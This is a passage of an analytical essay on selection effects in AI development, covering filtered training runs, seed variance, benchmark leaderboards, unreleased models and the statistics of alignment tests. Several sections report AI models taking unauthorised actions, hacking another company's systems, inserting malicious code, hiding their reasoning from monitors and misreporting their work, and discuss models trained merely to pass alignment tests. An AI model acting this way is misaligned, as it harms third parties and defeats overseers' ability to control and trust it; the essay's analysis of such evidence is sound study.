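This leaves two places where a hard step could be. One is before the common ancestor. Nervous systems evolved only once, and something in the ancestor's neurons or genes may have made all the later brains possible. Something similar happened with eyes, which evolved many times but all use light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. The other place is between clever animals and humans. Shulman says in a set of slides that human intelligence may itself be a hard step from the level of a chimpanzee, crow or octopus. An octopus brain may also work in a way that evolution couldn't extend to human level, just as a chess program can beat any human at chess without being a good starting point for general intelligence.

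No other species on Earth has reached human-level intelligence, but this is only weak evidence that the last steps toward it were hard. Humans have wiped out many species and taken over the niche of the dominant tool user, so the first species to reach that level may usually prevent a second from doing so.

Human intelligence evolved within about 7 million years of our ancestors' split from those of chimpanzees, which is some evidence that this last stretch was not hard. In the example with four hard steps in 5 billion years, a given gap between steps would be that short only about 0.6% of the time, so a hard step that could begin only with apes like these fits the timing badly. If the step could have begun in any animal with a reasonably large brain, it may have been possible for hundreds of millions of years before it happened, which is a normal wait for a hard step. Shulman and Bostrom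 conclude that the evolutionary record is compatible with Hard Intelligence under SSA but rules out many particular versions of it, so the record should still make us somewhat more confident that human-level AI is feasible.

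## Which training runs outsiders get to see

People who build AI models can see their own failures, but few outsiders can. By the time the public hears about a model, it has usually passed four filters, each of which distorts a different conclusion. Its developers chose the design, data and training settings because they had worked in small experiments. The large run then finished, perhaps after restarts. The company released the model, and someone published an account of it.

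| Filter | Conclusion it distorts | Usual direction of the error |
|---|---|---|
| The recipe worked at small scale | A method works | New training ideas seem to succeed more often than they do |
| The run finished | Training is stable | Large runs seem to go wrong less often than they do |
| The company released the model | Released models show how models of this kind behave | Models seem better behaved, and the best ones less capable, than they are |
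| Someone reported the run | Development is cheap | The cost of the final run seems to be the whole cost |

Publicity also has an opposite effect on beliefs about safety, because an alarming run makes news and an ordinary one does not.

### From small experiments to a large run

Companies try out ideas on a smaller scale before committing to a large run. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) describe the final run as the last step in a long, expensive process of exploration. Ideas that fail early rarely get a large run, so outsiders mostly see the ones that passed.

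Suppose a company has 100 ideas for improving training, and 10 of them would help a large model. Its small-scale test passes 8 of those 10, along with 18 of the 90 that would not help. If the company then tries all 26 at full size, 8 work, or 31%. An outsider who counts only the large runs will think that 31% of such ideas work, although only 10% of the original 100 would.

For any one idea that passed the test, 31% is the right figure, so the filter misleads only people who ask about training ideas in general. The test also rejected two ideas that would have helped. Since neither got a large run, the company doesn't find out about them either. (If the company picks the idea with the best score, it adds another error, because part of that score is luck.)

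### Fifty runs with none left out

Measuring how often training goes wrong requires a set of runs from which nobody has removed the failures. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) provide one for small language models. They started with the five smallest models in Pythia, an open family with one run at each size. These models have from 14 million to 410 million parameters (the weights that training adjusts). At each size they trained nine more models, changing the seed but keeping the same code, settings and collection of text. With the five original runs, this makes 50, all of them public.

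A comparison of the ten finished models of each size, on four tests where every model did better than guessing, found only two whose accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average. Both had 410 million parameters, and they were also the only two runs with loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in a model's prediction error during training.

van der Wal and colleagues conclude that training is largely stable, which is a fair description of 48 runs in 50. At the largest size, however, two runs in ten went wrong, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 56%. If bad runs were equally likely at every size, both would be at the largest size only about 4% of the time. This suggests that instability may increase with size, but two cases are too few to establish it.

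A developer who had tested this recipe only at the four smaller sizes would have seen 40 good runs out of 40 and had no warning of trouble at 410 million parameters. Before 2025, people studying the 410-million-parameter model had only the original run, which was one of the eight good ones.

Restarts can completely hide a training recipe's failures. If one run in five goes wrong and a company repeats each bad run with a new seed, it needs 12.5 attempts on average to get ten good models. Anyone who sees only those ten will think the recipe never fails. Even without restarts, one good run is weak evidence of stability. A good run has probability 0.98 if the failure rate is 1 in 50 and 0.8 if it is 1 in 5, so seeing one favours the lower rate by only about 1.2 to 1. If the company would have restarted until a run succeeded, the ratio is 1 to 1, because outsiders would see a good run at either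 failure rate.

Identifying a bad run early may also be expensive. The weights of the two outliers began changing unusually long before their test scores fell. But van der Wal and colleagues could not reliably predict a run's final performance from its weights until it had completed at least 120,000 of its 143,000 steps. A company relying on this method would have paid for most of a bad run before abandoning it.

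Models with similar scores can still differ. Van der Wal and colleagues compared answers to individual questions and found that models of the same size with different seeds agreed only moderately, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) used five of the ten seeds to compare the probabilities that models assign to the next word or word fragment. Later in training, the larger models slowly became more alike, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. The seed also made more difference for rare words than for common ones.

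Ordinary variation between runs may therefore shrink as models grow, even if spikes become more frequent. If the pattern for rare words extends to other behaviour, a single released model is a better guide to how models from other runs of the same training setup would behave in common situations than in rare ones.

There is much less evidence from larger models. The Pythia family goes up to 12 billion parameters, with public data, settings and intermediate versions, so anyone can follow its largest run, but there is only one run of that size. According to van der Wal and colleagues, Madaan and others trained ten 7-billion-parameter models with different seeds in 2024 but did not make the intermediate versions public. A developer who publishes the log of a large run from its first day removes the second filter for that run, because readers can see every restart. Readers still can't learn from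 the log what another seed would have produced, and developers who expect trouble may be less willing to publish one.

Runs also stop for reasons other than instability. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, temporarily paused some training after its agents took unauthorised actions. Axios learned of the pause from a company blog post and reported it in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Without that post, a user of the finished model could not have known that training had stopped.

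### One recipe, three seeds

Seeds can also make a large difference when developers fine-tune a model, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned several models to reason in Greek, including one from Alibaba with about 35 billion parameters, but accuracy hardly changed. For several weeks they blamed the training data, and built five more data sets to fix it. Then they trained one version of the Alibaba model three times, changing only the seed.

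| Seed | Average score | Answers not in the requested form |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 3% |

The original model scored 77.2. With seed 43 alone, the researchers would have concluded that fine-tuning lowered the score by 8.5 points, and with either of the other seeds, by about one. The 7.7-point gap between the best and worst seeds was larger than any effect of data or method they had measured, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down. One finding about method survived because it rested on 15 separately trained versions. They calculated that confirming a 6.3-point difference between two versions would take about 11 seeds for each, and a 3.2-point difference about 40, which was more than they could run.

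Three runs give only a rough idea of how much the score varies. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimate a standard deviation of 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. They also trained only a small set of added weights and left the original ones unchanged, so their result doesn't show how much the seed matters when a developer trains a large model from scratch.

Other properties hardly changed. The model reasoned in Greek with all three seeds, and the typical length of its reasoning ranged from 132 to 152 words. A single run would have reliably shown the language of its reasoning but not its accuracy, and nobody could have known this without repeating the run. If a developer had started with seed 43, suspected a fault and retrained, readers would have seen a score of about 76 and no sign that the same recipe could produce 68.7.

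### Models that companies trained and did not release

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". Jain also criticized how it reported its work to users.

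OpenAI's methods produced this model, but anyone who judges those methods by the company's released models will leave it out. They will therefore overestimate how likely the models OpenAI has trained are to stay within their instructions, which is the behaviour the company tested.

The same decision may distort beliefs about other behaviour. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness, meaning the tendency to give up on a task when it becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra did better on laziness than earlier models. If the trade-off is general, a company that rejects models for overstepping will also tend to reject persistent ones, so released models will seem lazier than models of this kind usually are. Eddington's net caused a similar error by selecting for size, which made gills look universal.

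Companies have held models back for several reasons, and what outsiders miss depends on the reason.

| Model | What the company did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) | Released it in stages | It considered the model too dangerous |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, April 2026) | Gave access only to certain customers | A large increase in capabilities |
| Model 2 (Anthropic, August 2026) | Kept it for internal use | It was an exploratory version |
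| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI, September 2026) | Did not release it | It fell short on staying within scope |

The staged release of GPT-2 was a weak filter. The Decoder quotes the engineer Chip Huyen, who said at the time that releasing the model this way was not very useful because others could easily replicate the work. If someone else builds and publishes a similar model, outsiders can study that one instead.

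It is harder to say whether Mythos Preview failed to pass the filter. In documentation quoted by Gizmodo, Anthropic says it decided not to make the model generally available because of the jump in capabilities. Axios, in *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), reports that Anthropic had never formally planned a general release of this version. Both accounts can be true, but a list of models withheld for safety would include Mythos Preview if it relied on the first account and might omit it if it relied on the second.

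Model 2 seems more powerful than Mythos, and Anthropic's staff use it heavily. The company told Axios (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026) that it routinely trains and evaluates many versions it does not intend to release. Not all of these are failures, and outsiders who ignore them will underestimate what the company can build.

The release filter does not remove every poor result, so outsiders can sometimes learn from a company's disappointments as well as its successes. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025, and according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, many people thought it fell short. Josh You, an analyst at the research organisation Epoch AI, believes that OpenAI considered the model worse at coding than a smaller one from Anthropic.

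Released models differ from unreleased ones partly because the unreleased ones are unfinished. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that its unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", as Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). (A misaligned model behaves in ways its developers did not intend.) A company may train such behaviour out of a model before release. Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview mentions rare cases in which previous versions of the model had actively obscured what they were doing. If further training removed this behaviour, the bad case was corrected rather than discarded, and the public sees the corrected model.

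A much broader claim about unreleased models appeared in November 2026. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, the journalist Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies have models far more powerful than those they have released and have struggled to make these models safe enough for the public. Some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or gave human monitors a misleading account of it. Employees were debating whether to keep future models inside the companies or even stop training new ones.

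If these people are right, outsiders who judge by released models will underestimate both how capable current methods can make a model and how hard such a model is to control. The error will grow if the companies keep more of their best models to themselves. But the sources are anonymous, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter than contented ones. In reply, neither company denied that stronger models exist. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

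OpenAI has published figures that support part of this account. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the prediction error of the company's models on a fixed sample of its own code. Measured after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text, the error is about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce new results in mathematics. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds a huge improvement between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model.

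These figures let outsiders compare an unreleased model with earlier ones on the same scale, which they can rarely do. The figures leave out everything after pretraining, and OpenAI admits that the sample of code is small. Companies usually treat such numbers as trade secrets, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that no details are available from other laboratories.

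### What the final run leaves out of the cost

When people discuss the cost of training a leading model, they often mean the cost of the final training run. That run produces a named product, so outsiders can at least try to estimate its size. Companies rarely disclose what they spent on earlier work. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, estimated how much of three companies' spending on computing for research and development went to final training runs.

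| Company | Spending period | Total R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Total for each dollar spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |

Someone who counted only the final training runs would underestimate these companies' R&D compute spending by a factor of four to ten.

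The estimates are rough. For OpenAI, Epoch AI relied on press reports of $3 billion a year for training and $1 billion for research, but the $1 billion was one year's portion of a cost spread over several years. Epoch assumed two years, which makes the full research cost $2 billion. If it was four years, the total rises from $5 billion to $7 billion and the final runs' share of it falls to about 7%. The cost of the final runs is also uncertain, since Epoch estimates that GPT-4.5 used anywhere from 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days.

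MiniMax's higher share depends largely on its Hailuo video models. Without them, the share would be about 12%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. That figure is somewhat too low, because the total still includes the research behind Hailuo. Z.ai's total covers only computing it bought from other companies, so its true share may be lower than 12.3%.

OpenAI's 9.6% is a share of money, so it doesn't mean that nine runs in ten fail. Most of the rest paid for small experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the company never released, rather than for failed attempts at a final product. An experiment that shows that an idea doesn't work is not a failed experiment. Some of the money may also have gone on successful models, because Denain and Wu don't count any that a company sold directly to customers without a public release.

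The share of computing spending that goes to final runs is a poor guide to how often full-size runs fail. Two hypothetical companies each spend $100 million on computing, including $10 million on the final run. The first spends the other $90 million on 900 experiments at $100,000 each, and its only full-size run succeeds. The second spends it on nine full-size runs, which all fail before the tenth succeeds. Both companies spend 10% on final runs, but none of the first company's full-size runs fail, compared with 90% of the second's.

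The share does set an upper limit on how many full-length runs outsiders never saw. After paying for its final runs, OpenAI had enough left for about nine more sets of runs at the same cost, Z.ai for about seven and MiniMax for about three. Wald needed to know how many planes had taken off, and these figures give at least a maximum for the comparable number of full-length runs. The real number is probably much lower, since experiments and data also cost money. Runs that a company abandoned early would have been cheaper, so there could have been more of those.

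These are also shares of spending rather than computation. Chips tend to sit idle more during experiments, while developers wait for results or fix faults, so the final runs probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending.

The cost of the final run is more misleading for some developers than for others. A company at the front of the field has to pay for the exploration. A competitor that can learn what worked from papers, rumours or a released model may be able to skip much of it, which makes the cost of its final run a better guide. On this theory, companies catching up should spend a larger share of their budget on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

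The three companies are also a filtered sample. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they sold stock to the public, and OpenAI's numbers came from investor documents that journalists later saw. Companies too small or too unsuccessful to attract such investors are missing, and they could divide their spending quite differently.

### Why alarming runs are easier to see

The release filter can make models seem safer than they are, but publicity can make them seem more dangerous. Suppose companies train 100 models and 20 of them misbehave seriously in tests. The companies release 5 of those 20 and 60 of the other 80. Journalists report on 15 of the 20 that misbehaved and 5 of the other 80.

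| Which models someone sees | Misbehaved | Did not | Share that misbehaved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Released ones | 5 | 60 | 8% |
| Ones in the news | 15 | 5 | 75% |

The odds that a visible model misbehaved are the true odds, 1 to 4, multiplied by how likely a misbehaving model is to become visible relative to a well-behaved one. A misbehaving model is a third as likely to be released, so the odds among released models are 1 to 12. It is 12 times as likely to be in the news, so the odds among models in the news are 3 to 1. Someone who uses released models and also reads the news has two biased samples. Averaging their misbehavior rates, about 8% and 75%, gives about 41%, but the true rate is 20%.

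The public has learned about unreleased models mostly from extreme cases. Mills cites an unreleased version of Claude that an Anthropic mathematician used to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem more than 150 years old, and the unreleased models that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Reporters have no reason to write about an exploratory model that writes ordinary code and causes no trouble. Publicity can therefore make unreleased models seem more capable and more dangerous than they typically are.

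Even a careful count of incidents is difficult to interpret without the number of tests. Axios's *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) lists, among other worrying events, 19 unsanctioned actions that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, recorded when it tested the hacking abilities of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. They included attempts to create fake identities online and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. If each test produced at most one such action, 19 actions in 100 tests would mean that about one test in five went wrong, while 19 in 100,000 would mean about one in 5,000.

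The model behind an incident may also be unusual. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of those 19 actions, and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. When Anthropic investigated its own cybersecurity incidents, it found that Mythos 5 seemed to be an outlier, with poor results on tests of recklessness and biased reasoning. People who treat Mythos 5 as typical of current models will probably overestimate how often the others behave this way. Anthropic has an interest in presenting its worst case as an exception, but the institute's count also supports that conclusion, unless the institute tested Mythos 5 far more than the other models.

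Companies may have their own reasons to publicise danger. Gizmodo quotes the complaint that talking up a model's dangers is a way to show how powerful it is. This is a good reason to discount a company's general warnings about its own products, but a weaker reason to dismiss the case of GPT-6.1 Astra. A company that withholds a finished model gives up the income from it. Jain also complained that the model had gone beyond its instructions, which is poor advertising for a product that works on a customer's behalf.

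One prominent disappointment can also strengthen doubts about a whole method. In late 2024, news reports said that making models larger had stopped producing worthwhile gains, and the release of GPT-4.5 a few months later seemed to confirm it. Transformer reported in 2025 that many people in the industry disagreed and expected only a pause. The losses that OpenAI later published suggest they were right, because thezvi finds that pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

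Which error is larger depends on where someone's evidence comes from. People who know AI models only as products will tend to underestimate how often training produces a badly behaved one, while those who know them mainly from incident reports will tend to overestimate it.

### Questions that the filters leave alone

A hospital that wants to know how often the models on sale make mistakes in medical summaries can test those models and ignore unreleased ones, because the models on sale are the whole reference class for that question. Rejected models and failed runs would matter only if the hospital wanted to know how likely the same training methods were to produce a good model next time.

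The hospital can often also make predictions. If it expects next year's products to go through the same kind of release decision, the record of released models is the right place to start, because the new ones will have passed the same filter. The prediction becomes less reliable if companies change their standards. OpenAI has adopted new safety requirements, so a model it would have released in 2025 might not pass now. According to Mills, people at both companies have also discussed whether to release their most advanced models at all.

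A filter is also harmless when it is unrelated to the property in question. Kirouane and Petrocheilos could have thrown away their low-scoring run without changing their conclusion about language, since the model reasoned in Greek with all three seeds. But they would have badly underestimated how often the model failed to answer in the requested form, which happened 41% of the time in that run and at most 10% in the other two.

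The reference class for the total risk from AI development has to include unreleased models, because things can go wrong while companies build and use them. Anthropic's staff use Model 2 for coding and other work although the public can't, and the attack on Hugging Face began inside a test and reached another company's systems.

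## Models chosen because they scored best or passed a test

A developer that has trained several versions of a model usually releases the one that did best in testing, and outsiders never see the others. This choice also distorts the evidence about the released version, because every test score is partly luck and the version with the highest score probably had more luck than the rest.

### The best of ten equal models

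Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, each of which would answer 70% of questions correctly in the long run. The developer tests each version on its own random sample of 500 questions. Chance alone will spread the ten scores around 70%, with a standard deviation of about 2 points. The developer will publish the highest score, which will be about 73% on average.

If the scores follow a normal distribution, the expected lead of the best version over the average depends only on the number of versions and the standard deviation.

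| Number of equally good versions | Expected lead of the best one, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

If the developer tests the winner on 500 new questions, its expected score is 70%, because its luck on the old questions doesn't carry over. The version that came last, with about 67%, should also score about 70% on new questions. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If the developer had picked one version before seeing any scores, that version's first score would have been a fair estimate.

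When the versions really differ, picking the best one is still sensible, but its score is too high. Write s for the standard deviation of their true quality and e for that of the luck in their scores. On a fresh test, the winner keeps on average a share of its lead equal to

s² / (s² + e²).

If s and e are both 2 points, the best of ten leads the average by about 4.4 points on the first test and 2.2 on a fresh one. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much of the lead remained when language models rewrote their own instructions. A program scored four rewrites at a time and picked the best. When it scored them on only 16 questions, the best rewrite kept 1% to 51% of its lead on other questions, depending on the model and task.

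The same thing happens on public rankings, even if every developer submits only one model. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied 14 tests, including SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks. Two of its 173 ranked models tied for first place with 79.2%. To estimate how much of that score was luck, the researchers repeatedly drew random samples of the tasks, ranked the models on each one, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full set. After adjusting for sample size, they concluded that the leaders' scores were about 0.9 points too high. The top score on this test rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

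They also split each test's tasks in half, used one half to rank the models and rescored them on the other. On average across the 14 tests, the top model's score was off by 2.38 points, which their correction reduced to 0.73. (Half a test has fewer tasks than a whole one, so luck matters more.)

The estimate of 0.9 points is smaller than the simple theory suggests. A score of 79% on 500 tasks has a standard error of 1.8 points, so the top score among 13 equally good models would be about 3 points too high if each model attempted different tasks. But every model on the ranking attempts the same tasks, so a set that happens to be easy raises all the scores together and doesn't help any one model come first.

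### Private versions on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where people ask a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them, and one that leads by 17 points should win about 52%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that a few companies were privately testing many versions of a model on the site and publishing only the best result. Between January and March 2025, the researchers found 27 private versions from Meta, which was preparing to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They identified the versions by asking each anonymous model who had trained it, so some attributions may be wrong. According to the abstract of the conference version, the provider with 27 private versions made one model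 public, which ranked second. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose own models compete on the site.

To show how much a company could gain, Singh and colleagues simulated versions whose scores varied around an average of 1200. According to the paper's summary of findings, testing ten versions raises the best score by about 100 points, but the main text and an appendix give a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. These results can't both come from the same simulation, because the first requires a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27. Arena, the site's operator, replied that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily and that the size of the gain depended on it. Arena is right, and neither figure measures what any company actually gained.

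The gain from luck alone is easier to calculate because it depends on the number of votes. Singh and colleagues put the standard deviation of a score at 6.3 points after 3,000 votes, and their formula gives 11 points after 1,000. Multiplying the standard deviation by the leads in the earlier table gives the expected gain when all the versions are equally good.

| Versions tested | Gain from luck with 1,000 votes each | Gain from luck with 3,000 votes each |
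|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

For 50 versions and 3,000 votes, Arena estimated that luck could add about 11 points, and Singh and colleagues estimated 17.7. The higher figure is too high because they used an approximation that Hu and Tang warn is accurate only for very large numbers of versions. The two sides therefore roughly agree, and both estimates are much less than 100 points.

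In a live experiment, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Cohere's model Aya-Vision-8B under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly replied that the margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlapped, so the scores gave no evidence that the copies differed. But with margins of this size, a company that publishes the higher of two such scores still gains about 6 points on average from luck.

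The researchers then submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well in Cohere's own tests. The two versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The 38-point gap is about twice its standard error, so the versions probably did differ in quality, though the true gap could be much smaller.

If versions differ, much of the gain from choosing the best one is real. Suppose ten versions have true scores with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each receives 3,000 votes. The highest score will be about 32 points above the average, and only 3 of those points will be luck. People who use that version therefore get nearly all of the quality its score indicates. Arena similarly argued that its site helps companies find their best models, and that a good test should do so. But the score is a misleading guide to the company's typical model,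 or to how its methods compare with those of a rival that submitted only one version.

A version can also be better at winning votes on Chatbot Arena without being better at anything else. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned one model on three mixtures of data. When 70% of the data came from the site, the model won 49.9% of comparisons with a rival model on questions taken from the site, up from 23.5% when none of it did. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed. Arena objected that an AI judge, not people, had decided those comparisons. The experiment still suggests that it matters where a version is retested, because new votes on the same site would remove luck but not a real advantage that exists only there.

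In its 2025 reply, Arena promised to label a model's score provisional until it had received 2,000 votes after release, if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel. The policy updated in April (Arena, 2026) goes further and treats the score of any model that a company first tested anonymously as "preliminary" until the model receives enough new votes. If the site pools old and new votes, an error due to early luck shrinks only gradually. A score that was 10 points too high after 3,000 votes would still be 5 points too high after 3,000 more.

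The policy also says every company may test several versions, a practice the researchers believed only some companies had known about. It does not adopt their proposals to publish all private results and to limit the number of versions. Arena still reports those results only to the company, so a reader can't tell whether a released model was the only one tested or the best of 27.

### Keeping only the models that pass

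Developers can also use a test to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Suppose only 10% of the training recipes they might try produce an aligned model, meaning one that behaves as they intended. They have a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned ones fail. They pick a recipe at random, train a model and test it. If the model fails, they discard it and try another random recipe.

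Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be aligned, and 90 of those would pass. Of the 900 misaligned models, 90 would also pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned, up from 10% before the test. The developers would need between five and six attempts on average to get a pass.

As long as the developers know that the base rate of aligned models is 10%, a model that passes on the twentieth attempt is exactly as likely to be aligned as one that passes on the first. This is because the earlier failures were different models from different recipes, and the test was just as strict each time. Similarly, if a cook keeps baking until a cake comes out right, that cake is still good, even though it tells her visitor nothing about the recipe.

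It may not be possible to build a test this accurate. If only 1% of recipes produce aligned models, and an aligned model is only twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. Using several tests would help if their mistakes were independent. In the original example, a model that passed two such tests would have a 90% chance of being aligned. Tests that miss the same kinds of bad behaviour would add much less.

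### Training a model to pass

The developers could include the test in training and penalise a model whenever it fails, instead of discarding the models that fail. This might be cheaper, but it can make a pass completely uninformative.

Suppose that each misaligned model that fails the test needs only a small change to its weights to pass, but a much larger one to become aligned. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, so it will probably find the small change. If it does, then out of 1,000 models, the 900 misaligned ones stay misaligned but pass, and the 100 aligned ones pass too. A model that passes has a 10% chance of being aligned, the same as before the test.

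A buyer who switches each lamp on for a minute will reject most of the bad ones. If the factory repairs every bad lamp just enough to last a minute, the buyer will accept them all. Unlike discarding the failures, which changes which lamps the buyer sees, these repairs change the lamps themselves, so the test no longer separates good from bad. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

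The loss is likely in this example but not certain, because it depends on which changes training produces. Some researchers conclude that developers should never train against an alignment test and should use it only to reject finished models. Others reply that this conclusion is based only on the likelihood ratio, and that training against a test can also change the base rate. The table compares four invented cases.

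| What the developers do | Share of models that are aligned | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Chance that a passing model is aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the test only to reject models | 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Train against it, which teaches models only to pass | 10% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Train against it, which also makes more models aligned | 60% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
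| Train against a poor test that aligned models find harder to pass | 10% | 50% | 100% | 5% |

In the third case, the developers ruin the test as a measure but are more likely to get an aligned model. This could happen if they train against the test early, while the model is too weak to cheat and its aims are still easy to change. The last case could arise if the test rewards a model for admitting few mistakes, since an honest model would admit more than a deceptive one.

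Cost also matters, because developers who can afford only two large runs have a 33% chance of getting a pass in the first case. Most of the time, they would have to give up or release a model that failed. The reply shows that the effect on the base rate could outweigh the damage to the test, but whether it does for any real alignment test is an empirical question.

The line between selecting and training is also less sharp in practice than in the example. Developers usually base new recipes on earlier ones that scored well, so they can gradually fit their methods to a test without including it in training. Hu and Tang found this with ordinary tasks. Their program repeatedly rewrote a model's instructions, without changing its weights, and kept a rewrite if it scored better on the same set of questions. In most cases the final score was higher than the model's accuracy on other questions,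 by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 questions and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. A larger test is harder to fit by accident, but using it repeatedly still makes the score less trustworthy.

### Failures that outsiders never hear about

The number of failures didn't matter when the developers knew the base rate. Outsiders usually don't know it, so for them the number of failures is evidence about how good the recipes are. Suppose that, before seeing any results, outsiders think the share of recipes that produce aligned models is equally likely to be 50% or 1%. Suppose also that the attempts are independent and the test is as accurate as before. These base rates are invented, and the results below are calculated from them.

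A random model passes with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 if the base rate of aligned models is 50%, and 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.108 if it is 1%. A model that passes has a 90% chance of being aligned at the higher base rate and an 8.3% chance at the lower one. To find the overall probability that the model is aligned, an outsider has to weight these two figures by how likely each base rate is given the observed number of failures.

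| First pass came on attempt | Chance that the base rate is 50% | Chance that the model is aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 75% |
| 2 | 72% | 67% |
| 3 | 59% | 57% |
| 5 | 31% | 34% |
| 10 | 2% | 10% |
| 20 | less than 0.01% | 8% |

The models in the first and last rows passed the same test, but one is about nine times as likely to be aligned as the other. Nineteen failures in a row would be very unlikely if half the recipes worked, so an outsider who sees them can be almost certain that the base rate is 1%. The pass on the twentieth attempt is then probably a false positive.

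If the developer reports only that a model passed, and would have kept trying for as long as necessary, the outsider learns nothing about the base rate. Both possible base rates remain equally likely, so the probability that the model is aligned is (90% + 8.3%) / 2, or about 49%. This figure averages over every number of failures the developer might be hiding. It is too low if the first model passed and much too high if the developer needed 20 attempts.

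An outsider who knows the maximum number of attempts the developer could have made can estimate slightly better whether the model is aligned. If the limit was ten, the developer would almost certainly have produced a passing model at the higher base rate, but would have had a 32% chance of failing every time at the lower one. The existence of a passing model is then some evidence for the higher base rate, and the chance that the model is aligned rises to 57%.

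If every developer that passed on the first attempt would say so, one that doesn't report its number of attempts must have failed at least once. With no limit on attempts, this lowers the chance that its model is aligned from 49% to 38%.

These calculations assume that attempts are independent given the base rate. Real attempts usually share data, code and people. In the extreme case, every attempt uses the same recipe, and the recipe alone determines whether the models are aligned, so each test result is evidence about all of them. Starting from the base rate of 10%, a pass on the first attempt still raises the probability that the model is aligned to 50%, but a failure followed by a pass leaves it at 10%, and two failures followed by a pass lower it to about 1%. If a developer keeps retraining with this recipe until a model passes, and hides the failures, the pass gives outsiders no reason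 to move from 10%.

Correlation can also make failures less informative. If 19 models are nearly identical, the test may reject all of them for the same reason, perhaps mistakenly. An outsider who counts them as 19 separate failures will then be too pessimistic about the developer's other recipes. The outsider needs to know how many different ideas the developer tried, which a count of training runs doesn't show.

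The calculation also changes if developers learn from their failures, because the recipe that finally passes may be better than the ones before it. Suppose that after 19 failures they find and fix a flaw in their data, which raises the base rate from 1% to 50%. If the test works as before, a model that passes is aligned with probability 90%. Suppose instead that they changed only what the test could detect, so that misaligned models now pass as often as aligned ones. The base rate is then still 1%, and a model that passes is aligned with probability 1%. In either case, the developers could truthfully report 19 failures, a change to the recipe and a pass.

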